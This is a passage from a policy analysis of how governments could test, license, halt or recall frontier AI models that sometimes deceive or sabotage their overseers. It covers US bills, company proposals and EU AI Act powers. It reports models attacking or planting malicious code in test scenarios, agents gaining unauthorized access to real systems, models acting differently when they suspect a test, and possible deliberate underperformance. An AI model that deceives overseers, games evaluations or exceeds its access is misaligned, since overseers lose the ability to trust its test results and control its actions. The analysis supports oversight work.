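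The last column matters because GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack if doing so were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of these runs, but Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions in about 30% of its own simulation runs with it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The two tests used different scenarios and probably different definitions of failure. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both, so the ranking seems more trustworthy than either rate.

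### Why fewer attacks are hard to interpret

Anthropic's newer models might attack less because the company trained them better, or because they more often realize that someone is testing their alignment. In the UK AISI comparison, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while the institute says it cannot rule out awareness of the test.

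A model that recognizes a test and behaves well may also behave well in real use. But a model that behaves well only during tests would produce the same results, so testers can't use those results to tell the two apart.

Evaluation awareness is a growing problem. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal workings during tests. In 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this appeared to affect something it chose to do, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on behavior. Without that information, an outsider can't correct the failure rates for evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among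 its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model may also decide that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting an alignment test. That could push the results in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks nobody is real may see no reason to hold back. In the eight-model comparison, GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the auditor had made up the results of the model's actions, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

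This doesn't make the attacks harmless. In one run GPT-6 Astra decided that a string was fake because it thought the string had 63 characters, when it had 64. Models also sometimes think they are in a simulation when they are doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for this in the company's internal use. They advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing around it is real. That seems right, since Mythos 5 said the same about real developers.

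### How many runs are enough

The example model's 2% failure rate has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points, so a range of roughly two standard errors either way is 1.1% to 2.9%. The Wilson method, which works better for rates near zero, gives the 95% interval already used for this model, 1.3% to 3.1%. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't change the conclusion that the model sometimes deceives or sabotages.

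Showing that a model almost never fails takes many more runs. If a model fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 clean runs, such as those of Opus 5.5, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean runs. That is 1,000 a day for 30 days, and 60 times as many as in UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra.

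The effort would be worthwhile for a widely used model. If 100 of the released model's daily tasks resemble the test scenarios, as assumed earlier, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one incident every 100 days instead of two a day.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one scenario usually aren't. The 300 runs of Opus 5.5 covered 100 scenarios, three times each. If the scenario entirely determined the result, the test would amount to 100 trials and the upper bound would be 3%. A tester who can do 30,000 runs should therefore use most of them on new scenarios. Computers can carry out many runs at once, but inventing thousands of realistic and truly different scenarios is harder.

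Evaluation awareness weakens both figures further. Suppose the example model recognized 400 of its 1,000 runs as tests and behaved well in all of them. Its 20 failures then came from the other 600 runs, a rate of 3.3%. If it recognized 900, the rate in the other 100 would be 20%. Similarly, if a model recognized 90% of 30,000 clean runs as tests, only the other 3,000 would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Testers don't know how many runs to discount, because the model's reasoning doesn't always show when it has recognized a test. Adding runs doesn't help, since the extra runs are also tests.

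Rare failures can be hard to find even after they have happened. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

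### What a 30-day test can establish

Thirty days is plenty of time to catch a common failure. If a model fails in 2% of runs, 150 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and testers could do that many in a day or two once the scenarios were ready. They could also compare the model with its predecessor on the same scenarios. The difference between 29% for GPT-6 Astra and 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance. They could use the remaining time to find out what makes the failure more or less likely, as UK AISI did by adding one sentence to the instructions.

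A clean result is much weaker evidence, because testers mostly find what they look for. Anthropic's June assessment rated Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8, but in UK AISI's later scenarios Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Nobody had tested for that behavior in June. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

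Working out why a model misbehaved is likely to take more than 30 days. UK AISI noticed the incident on July 28 and published its analysis on October 23, 87 days later, even though it had full access to the model's reasoning and Anthropic's cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to an initial eight weeks for its independent investigation of Anthropic's other incidents. Officials with 30 days to examine the example model would probably have to decide about its release without knowing why it sometimes deceives its overseers or how often it would do so in real use.

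## Requiring a license before release or ordering a stop after a finding

After 30 days of testing, nobody has shown that the example model is either safe or dangerous, and the law has to settle what happens to a model like that. If the law requires a license, the developer can't release the model until it shows that the model is safe enough. If the government can only order a stop, the developer may release the model until the government shows that it is dangerous.

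### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters little when the evidence is clear. If a model failed most realistic tests, the government would refuse it a license under a licensing law and order a stop under a law that requires a finding first.

The example model is a harder case because neither the developer nor officials can tell whether it would deceive or sabotage twice a day or once in 500 days. Suppose one law allows a release only if the developer shows that the model will do so less than once a month, and another lets officials stop a model if they show that it will do so more than once a month. With the same threshold and the same evidence, the developer gets no license under the first law, but the model goes on sale under the second.

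The burden of proof matters more when a model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), because nobody knows how many of the example model's 980 good runs to discount. This doubt weakens the developer's case for a license and the government's case for a stop order.

The wording of a law can narrow the gap between requiring a license and ordering a stop. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes strict licensing, in which a firm needs a regulator's explicit approval based on experiments that demonstrate safety. A license that officials must grant unless they find a serious fault is much closer to a stop order. A stop order is closer to strict licensing if it requires only reasonable grounds for suspicion. Such an order would easily cover the example model, since 20 recorded failures are surely grounds for suspicion.

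The burden also affects how hard developers look for problems. Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a regulator will usually want more evidence than a company would collect for itself, so a company tests more when it needs approval. A developer that faces only a stop order has less reason to look for problems, because whatever it finds could support an order against it. Lawmakers can partly correct this by requiring tests and reports whether or not they also require a license.

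### Proposals for licensing and review

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) set out an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* and described two kinds of license. A developer would need a deployment license to offer a model widely. It might also need a development license, which could require it to protect the weights from theft and assess the risks before training. They thought a deployment license might not be enough, because thieves could steal a model before release and developers use models internally. For the example model, only a development license would cover the months in which its developer has already been using it.

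They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. They thought licenses made sense only for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other rules could not control. They also warned that rules written too early might be hard to change and might burden safety research.

In December 2024 a bipartisan group of five senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before releasing a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to run a test designed by the office and send in the results. The under secretary in charge could have opened a review of up to 90 days. If the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security,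 the under secretary could have prohibited its release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

This only partly resembled a license. The under secretary had to find that the model was dangerous, so the burden was on the government. The text also did not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to finish, though later regulations on timing might have done so.

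The bill would also have done little about misalignment. It barred the office from requiring tests for anything except the five listed risks. The test was for misuse, since it was meant to measure how much a model increased those risks compared with what a person could do without it. The example model could easily pass it while deceiving its own developer.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) does cover misalignment. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department to collect data on how likely a model is to cause various incidents. One of these is "scheming behavior", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the model, for example by hiding its abilities or trying to get around oversight. The example model did this in at least some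 of its 20 failures.

Its developer would have to take part in the program and, if the Secretary of Energy asked, hand over the model's weights, code and training data. A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to forbid a release because of a test result, so a developer that cooperated could release the model whatever the tests showed. The department would send the developer a report on the risks and could recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to adopt them.

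The Secretary might have some informal power to delay a release. The bill sets no deadline for testing and doesn't define when a developer has finished participating, so an official could keep asking for more material. But the material has to be "necessary" to the program, and a developer could challenge a request that seemed to be a pretext. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) also concludes that the bill gives the department no real regulatory oversight. But it calls the duty to provide information, which is backed by a fine, a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into active regulation.

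The fine may matter less than the ban on release. S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum, whereas S. 5616 capped the fine at $1 million a day. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies often treat fines as a budget item, while drug companies obey the rules because they can't sell anything without approval. S. 2938 uses the threat of a ban on release to get developers to take part in testing, but not to get them to fix what the tests find.

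Hawley and Blumenthal left licensing for later. Within 360 days of their bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action on the bill since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. Some later proposals would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one of them, a Senate draft with a power to block unsafe models.

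### A mandatory test without a veto

S. 2938 is close to a middle option in which the developer must submit a model for testing but the government can't block its release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) gives the fullest version of this option. It proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

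Two weeks later Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a markup of the proposal under the same title. Khan argues that an evaluator who can't withhold permission isn't really a gate, and compares the arrangement to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. A developer that ignored CAISI's advice would risk its reputation and might later have to pay damages for severe harm. Khan thinks this would work for most of the framework, but not for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit can't undo one.

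Khan's objection to the deadline seems even stronger. The requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most work, because it would miss more deadlines then, and each missed deadline would let a developer release its model. Khan suggests a limited extension instead.

Publication would still help customers of the example model, who would learn about its 20 failures and might delay using it or monitor it more closely. But they couldn't protect other people from it, and the developer could reasonably decide to accept the bad publicity. OpenAI, for example, was free to release GPT-6 Astra after UK AISI's test results. The company made that decision alone, though it may have been the right one.

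Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a different proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). It says there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Under one of its several options, an agency could act only on particular grounds, such as a missing risk report, an independent evaluator who had too little time or access, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. To limit abuse, the law could forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk and require it to ask a court for an order.

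This divides the burden of proof. The developer must make sure that good evidence exists, but the model can go on sale unless somebody finds it dangerous. An agency could act against the example model if its evaluator had not had time to investigate the 20 failures, but probably not if the evaluator had plenty of time and still couldn't say how serious they were. Both companies are proposing rules for themselves, which is a reason to read the details carefully. They disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model at all.

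### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Carpenter and Ezell, who examined the idea of an "FDA for AI," describe drug approval as combining required tests with a veto, each strengthening the other. Companies follow the FDA's testing rules because they need its approval. They also want to keep its trust, because newer drugs are more profitable than older ones and every new drug needs approval. That incentive should carry over well to AI developers, which depend on a steady supply of new models.

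Other features of drug regulation carry over less well. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a model can change when its developer retrains it or a customer connects it to new tools, so the law would have to say which changes require a new review. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but an unreleased model could still do harm if someone stole its weights and used them.

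Carpenter and Ezell consider testing perhaps the most important difference. Drug reviewers know many of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and can use large trials to estimate how likely each one is. Some of the worst possible results of AI have never happened, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell note that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

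The shortage of data has eased since 2024, and UK AISI now tests some models in hundreds of runs. But a model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a drug affects a patient's liver the same way inside or outside a trial. Drug regulators often rely on indirect measures, such as whether a tumor has stopped growing, instead of waiting for survival data. Bad behavior in a simulated task is also an indirect measure, but nobody has established how well it predicts bad behavior in real use.

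Carpenter and Ezell's other main concern is enforcement, which is imperfect even for drugs. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later. Banking, another closely watched industry, had more than 60,000 government examiners in the United States in 2022. Carpenter and Ezell found no comparable oversight of AI developers, though they thought officials might detect unreported training from the enormous computing power it uses.

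Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for drug-style approval may not exist yet but could develop. American drug law also developed slowly. A 1906 law let the government inspect and remove medicines already on the market, but not block new ones. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof that they work in 1962. A government could follow the same path with AI, starting with stop orders and adding licenses as tests improve. The drawback, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that an early catastrophe might be hard to recover from.

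### Objections to licensing

Critics can object that developers would have no agreed test to pass. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, and that under OpenAI's proposal CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it tests. Whoever writes the test largely decides what counts as dangerous. Without a clear standard, the official in charge could turn licensing into a ban or a formality.

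The AI Now Institute's report offers a reply from Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The history partly supports this. In Carpenter and Ezell's account, the FDA's standards developed together with pharmacology and cancer research, so regulation helped produce the science but was not its only cause. That process took decades, which AI regulators may not have. Still, the lack of a test hurts whichever side has the burden of proof, and for a stop order that is the government, which can't prove that a model is dangerous without a test.

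Requiring a license could also protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers, testers and delays that a startup often can't. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues recognized the danger and suggested subsidies for smaller developers.

A better reply is to cover only companies that are already large. Anthropic would limit its rules to developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That would exempt nearly every startup, but it would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Carpenter and Ezell, however, suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, so the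 concentration that critics fear would make a licensing agency's job easier.

The objection about political misuse has become harder to dismiss since June 2026. In May, Loesel (2026) argued in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that an administration able to block a company's revenue could demand concessions. It might first ask for protection against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel points to China, where a registration system for AI services became a licensing system, and prefers voluntary testing by CAISI.

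But voluntary arrangements can give officials the same leverage, as the delay to GPT-5.6 showed. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a shift toward "ad hoc government control". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes drug-style approval for AI, called the White House's informal process "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". It argued that a system created by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals.

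Those protections have to be in the law, and they vary in strength. S. 5616 promised an explanation, a second review and an appeal, but the appeal went to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department had made the decision. Anthropic's option of going to court first would be a stronger check. Stop orders can be abused too, but an official has to act against a particular model to issue one, while a licensing official can hurt a company just by delaying.

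### When a 45-day halt is worth its cost

A simple calculation with invented figures shows what officials would need to believe before halting a model. Suppose that a 45-day halt costs the developer and its customers $50 million a day, or $2.25 billion in total. Suppose also that releasing the model could cause $100 billion of harm, and that the halt would avert half of it by giving the developer time to find and fix the fault. If p is the chance of that harm without a halt, the halt averts an expected p × 0.5 × $100 billion. It is worth its cost when

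p > $2.25 billion / (0.5 × $100 billion) = 4.5%.

The table shows how this break-even chance moves when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Starting value | Lower value | Break-even chance | Higher value | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of halt | 45 days | 15 days | 1.5% | 90 days | 9% |
| Cost per day | $50 million | $10 million | 0.9% | $200 million | 18% |
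| Possible harm | $100 billion | $10 billion | 45% | $1 trillion | 0.45% |
| Share of harm averted | 50% | 10% | 22.5% | 90% | 2.5% |

The possible harm is probably the hardest input to estimate, and people whose estimates of it differ by a factor of ten will get break-even chances that differ by the same factor. The share of that harm a halt would avert is easier to overlook. If the developer releases the same model unchanged after 45 days, the halt has only postponed the harm, and no chance of harm, however high, would justify the cost.

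A longer halt should avert more harm, but probably with diminishing returns, because a developer can make the simplest fixes in days, such as adding the sentence that reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks. Suppose that the first 15 days avert 30% of the harm and the next 30 days avert another 20%. The first 15 days cost $0.75 billion and are worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds 2.5%. The next 30 cost $1.5 billion and are worthwhile only if it exceeds 7.5%. If the chance is 5%, officials should order the 15-day halt and not extend it.

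The burden of proof matters here too. Officials might think that the chance of harm is either 1% or 10%, with no reason to favor one over the other. The average is 5.5%, so on the original figures the 45-day halt is worth an expected $2.75 billion and costs $2.25 billion. But officials might well lose in court if the law required them to prove that the chance was above 4.5%, while the developer would probably lose if it had to prove that the chance was below that.

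A license also delays models that nobody has reason to suspect. Suppose developers release 20 covered models a year, one with a 20% chance of causing the $100 billion harm and 19 with a 0.1% chance each. Holding all 20 for 45 days would cost $45 billion and avert about $11 billion of expected harm. Holding only the riskiest one would cost $2.25 billion and avert $10 billion. Stop orders look much better on these figures, but only if officials can tell which model is the riskiest. A license would cost less if the review took place while the developer was still finishing the model, since it might then add little or no delay.

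## Restricting or withdrawing a model under the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power under the 2024 AI Act to restrict an AI model or take it off the market. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement work. The EU does not license models, so a developer can release one without asking the office, which must then find a reason to act against it.

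### The duties behind the powers

The Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires them to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and Article 54 requires those outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

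Misalignment can count as a systemic risk. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, mention problems of control that arise when a model is not aligned with human intent. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to comply with the Act, makes loss of control one of four risks that its signatories must always assess. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

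These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the law firm WSGR, developers of models on the market by August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The example model is new, so it would not get this grace period.

### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office usually starts by talking to the developer. The European Commission calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as its first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where they are not enough.

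Before August the office had little else to rely on, and the results were mixed. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official complained in March that larger developers were hesitant to share information. By May the Commission had met Anthropic several times without getting access to Mythos, according to *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (Brussels Signal, 2026). Anthropic agreed to share the model in June, two months before it could have faced a fine for refusing.

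If dialogue fails, Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a developer must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. For the example model, officials would want the records of all 1,000 test runs and the developer's explanation of the 20 failures.

The Commission sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked how companies stop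 people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Euractiv says that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and can impose a fine only after that. This resembles EU competition law, in which a company faces no penalty for ignoring a "simple request" but can be liable for a misleading answer. The AI Act, however, allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. The two-step approach therefore looks like the Commission's choice, and it would use up time that officials dealing with the example model don't have.

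### Evaluating the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground suits the example model better because officials would not have to request documents first.

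The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also prompt an evaluation by sending the office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It doesn't oblige the office to act, and the office can start an evaluation without one. Its main value is probably that officials would find a reasoned warning from independent experts hard to ignore.

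The Commission can demand much deeper access than CAISI or UK AISI gets by agreement. Article 92 mentions source code and "further appropriate technical means". Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, procedural rules which the Commission adopted on July 20, this access may include the weights, the computers that run the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running, and anything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do.

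Industry groups objected to much of this while the rules were in draft. BSA (2026), which represents business software companies, argued that access to weights adds a risk of theft and is unnecessary because the Code of Practice lets outside evaluators work through an ordinary connection or on secure hardware. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, pointed out that developers need logs to detect intruders and that Article 55 requires them to keep their models secure.

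Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, defended both powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. He cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, where METR said it could not reliably detect a model that was underperforming on purpose. He also worried that a developer who could watch the tests might adapt the model to them. These seem good reasons for deep access when testing for misalignment, at least on machines that the developer continues to secure. The Commission kept both powers in the final rules.

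Uuk also asked for the rules to explicitly grant access to versions of a model without its safeguards. The final rules don't mention such versions, but they forbid constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", which may have the same effect.

### Measures up to a recall

After an evaluation, the Commission can turn to Article 93. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request a developer to:

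- comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- take steps to reduce a risk, if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping its further supply, while recalling it also means disabling it or getting it back from people who have it. If a model runs on the developer's servers, a withdrawal might stop new customers from signing up, and a recall would cut off existing ones.

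The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". The phrase's ordinary meaning suggests more than a suspicion but less than proof that harm will follow. The concern must also come from an evaluation under Article 92, so a bad result from tests by the developer or UK AISI would not be enough by itself.

If the AI Office reran the example model's tests and again found about 20 failures in 1,000, that would substantiate a fault, but officials would still have to connect the fault to large-scale harm. The connection would be weak if the model had lied about skipping a tedious check, but much stronger if it had tried to plant malicious code in widely used software, as Mythos 5 did.

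The phrase applies only to steps that reduce a risk. Under a literal reading, the Commission could withdraw a model on weaker evidence than it would need to demand better monitoring. A court would probably not accept that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A careful official would try to meet the higher standard in both cases.

The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure. If the developer offers commitments that address the systemic risk, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make them binding and close the matter. The example model's developer might offer to delay the release by a month, rewrite the model's instructions, and let the AI Office repeat the tests. This could be the quickest way to a binding result, since a developer that proposed the terms has little reason to fight them in court. But officials might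 accept a fix before anyone knows why the model deceived its overseers.

### How far a request binds

A developer may not decline a "request" to take its model off the market. Articles 91 and 92 state that developers "shall" supply the information and access requested. Article 93, which covers requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, has no such sentence, but Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure requested under it. A recital in Springlex, an unofficial online copy of the Act, also describes such requests as a way of making the Act's obligations "enforceable".

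A developer could still argue that a "request" isn't binding, because the Act uses the word "decision" for binding measures, as it does for commitments. This argument is fairly weak, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request. In substance, Article 93 gives the Commission the power to issue a stop order. But if the developer ignores the order, the Commission can only impose a fine and can't switch the model off itself.

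Sources disagree about the size of that fine. Christoph puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. The legal text does not support the lower ceiling. Article 101 lists four violations in one paragraph, under a single maximum of 3% or €15 million:

- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
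- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it misleadingly;
- failing to take a requested measure;
- refusing access for an evaluation.

The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which applies them to misleading information given to national authorities or to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems.

A company can be fined only if the violation was intentional or negligent, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum is €15 million for companies with annual turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover, or about 11 days' revenue, for larger ones. A large developer that expected a new model to bring in much more than that might be tempted to keep selling it and pay the fine.

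Daily penalties would remove most of that temptation. As Uuk points out, Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" but does not specify when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, specifies both. Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap in its procedural rules. The final version sets time limits for collecting the payments but no amount.

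### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the procedural rules gives the Commission a faster power. Before opening proceedings for a fine, it can order interim measures against a developer, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act, and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law (a *prima facie* infringement).

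CCIA Europe argues that this power is unlawful. Rules that implement an act cannot add to the powers the act grants, and in its view the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance law allow interim measures only against AI systems, the finished products built on models. It also objects that the rules give a developer no right to be heard first. Uuk supports it as an application of the precautionary principle, because faults in a model can quickly spread to every product that uses it. He wanted the rules to state that the power also covers models already on sale and remains available after proceedings begin. The Commission made neither change.

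CCIA Europe's objection has some merit. The procedural rules are based on two provisions that let the Commission set procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so an interim order only imposes earlier a restriction it could impose anyway. No court has decided the question, and the first developer to receive such an order would have good reason to raise the objection.

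This power is also hard to use in practice on the example model, because its developer may not have broken any rule. If the developer told the Commission about the model, tested it properly and reported the 20 failures honestly, officials would have to argue that it had not done enough to reduce the risk. They could act much more easily against a developer that had hidden the failures, even if its model were safer.

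### A model that is not yet on the market

The example model's release is 30 days away, and it is doubtful whether the Commission could use these powers before then. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* states that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before they are released in the EU, but the Act is less clear on this.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Articles 92 and 93 apply only to general-purpose AI models, so on this reading neither covers the example model yet.

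Other parts of the Act do apply before release. A developer that learns its model will count as having systemic risk must tell the Commission within two weeks. Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and a recital calls for testing before the first release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run. The procedural rules also refer to an order "preventing" a model from being made available, which would make most sense before release.

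These provisions can be reconciled without giving the Commission a power to block an unreleased model. A developer would have to test before release, but the Commission could act on a failure to test only once the model was on the market. That reading seems somewhat stronger, because it gives effect to the definition. But a court could reasonably decide that a finished model with a release date is no longer in "research, development or prototyping".

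The answer could change in two cases. If the developer gave the example model to even a few European partners early, it would probably count as being on the market, because the Act includes free supply in the course of business. If the model were a further-trained version of one already on sale in Europe, then under the Commission's guidelines the two would count as a single model, which the Act already covers.

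The Commission also has to find out about the failures in time. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to send the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk, describing their tests and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, and in some cases a developer may send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 working days later. Officials might learn of the 20 failures on the day customers get the model, or three weeks afterward. They could find out sooner through a compliance dialogue or from an employee using the whistleblower tool that, according to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched.

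### Internal use

Internal use is even harder for the Commission to regulate. A recital states that the Act's duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission concludes from this in its guidelines that a model does count as being on the market when it is used for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service.

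Much depends on what "essential" means. The example model is arguably essential to the service if it checks customers' requests for signs of misuse, but probably not if it helps researchers build the next model. Sabotage might do the most lasting damage in that research, however. A developer working in California could also argue that such research has nothing to do with the EU market.

An order under Article 93 would have the same limit, because restricting, withdrawing and recalling all concern a model's supply to others. The Commission could keep the example model from European customers while its developer continued to use it internally. To affect internal use, officials would have to ask for a risk-reducing step, such as closer monitoring of what the model does inside the company, and hope the developer did not contest it.

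### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has so far publicly used only the first of its formal powers, but it spoke more openly about the others after the August requests. On September 1, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step necessary to make companies meet their obligations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Ten days later, a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

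In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the summer's incidents as the first test of the rules. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, but lawyers disputed how far the Act applied. The dispute also matters for unreleased models, since several of the incidents happened during testing rather than in customer use. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning both companies by late November.

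As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92, measure under Article 93, interim order or fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It may have done more in private. It was also a new regulator with a small technical staff, and had held its enforcement powers over these models for only four months.

### How long a binding measure would take

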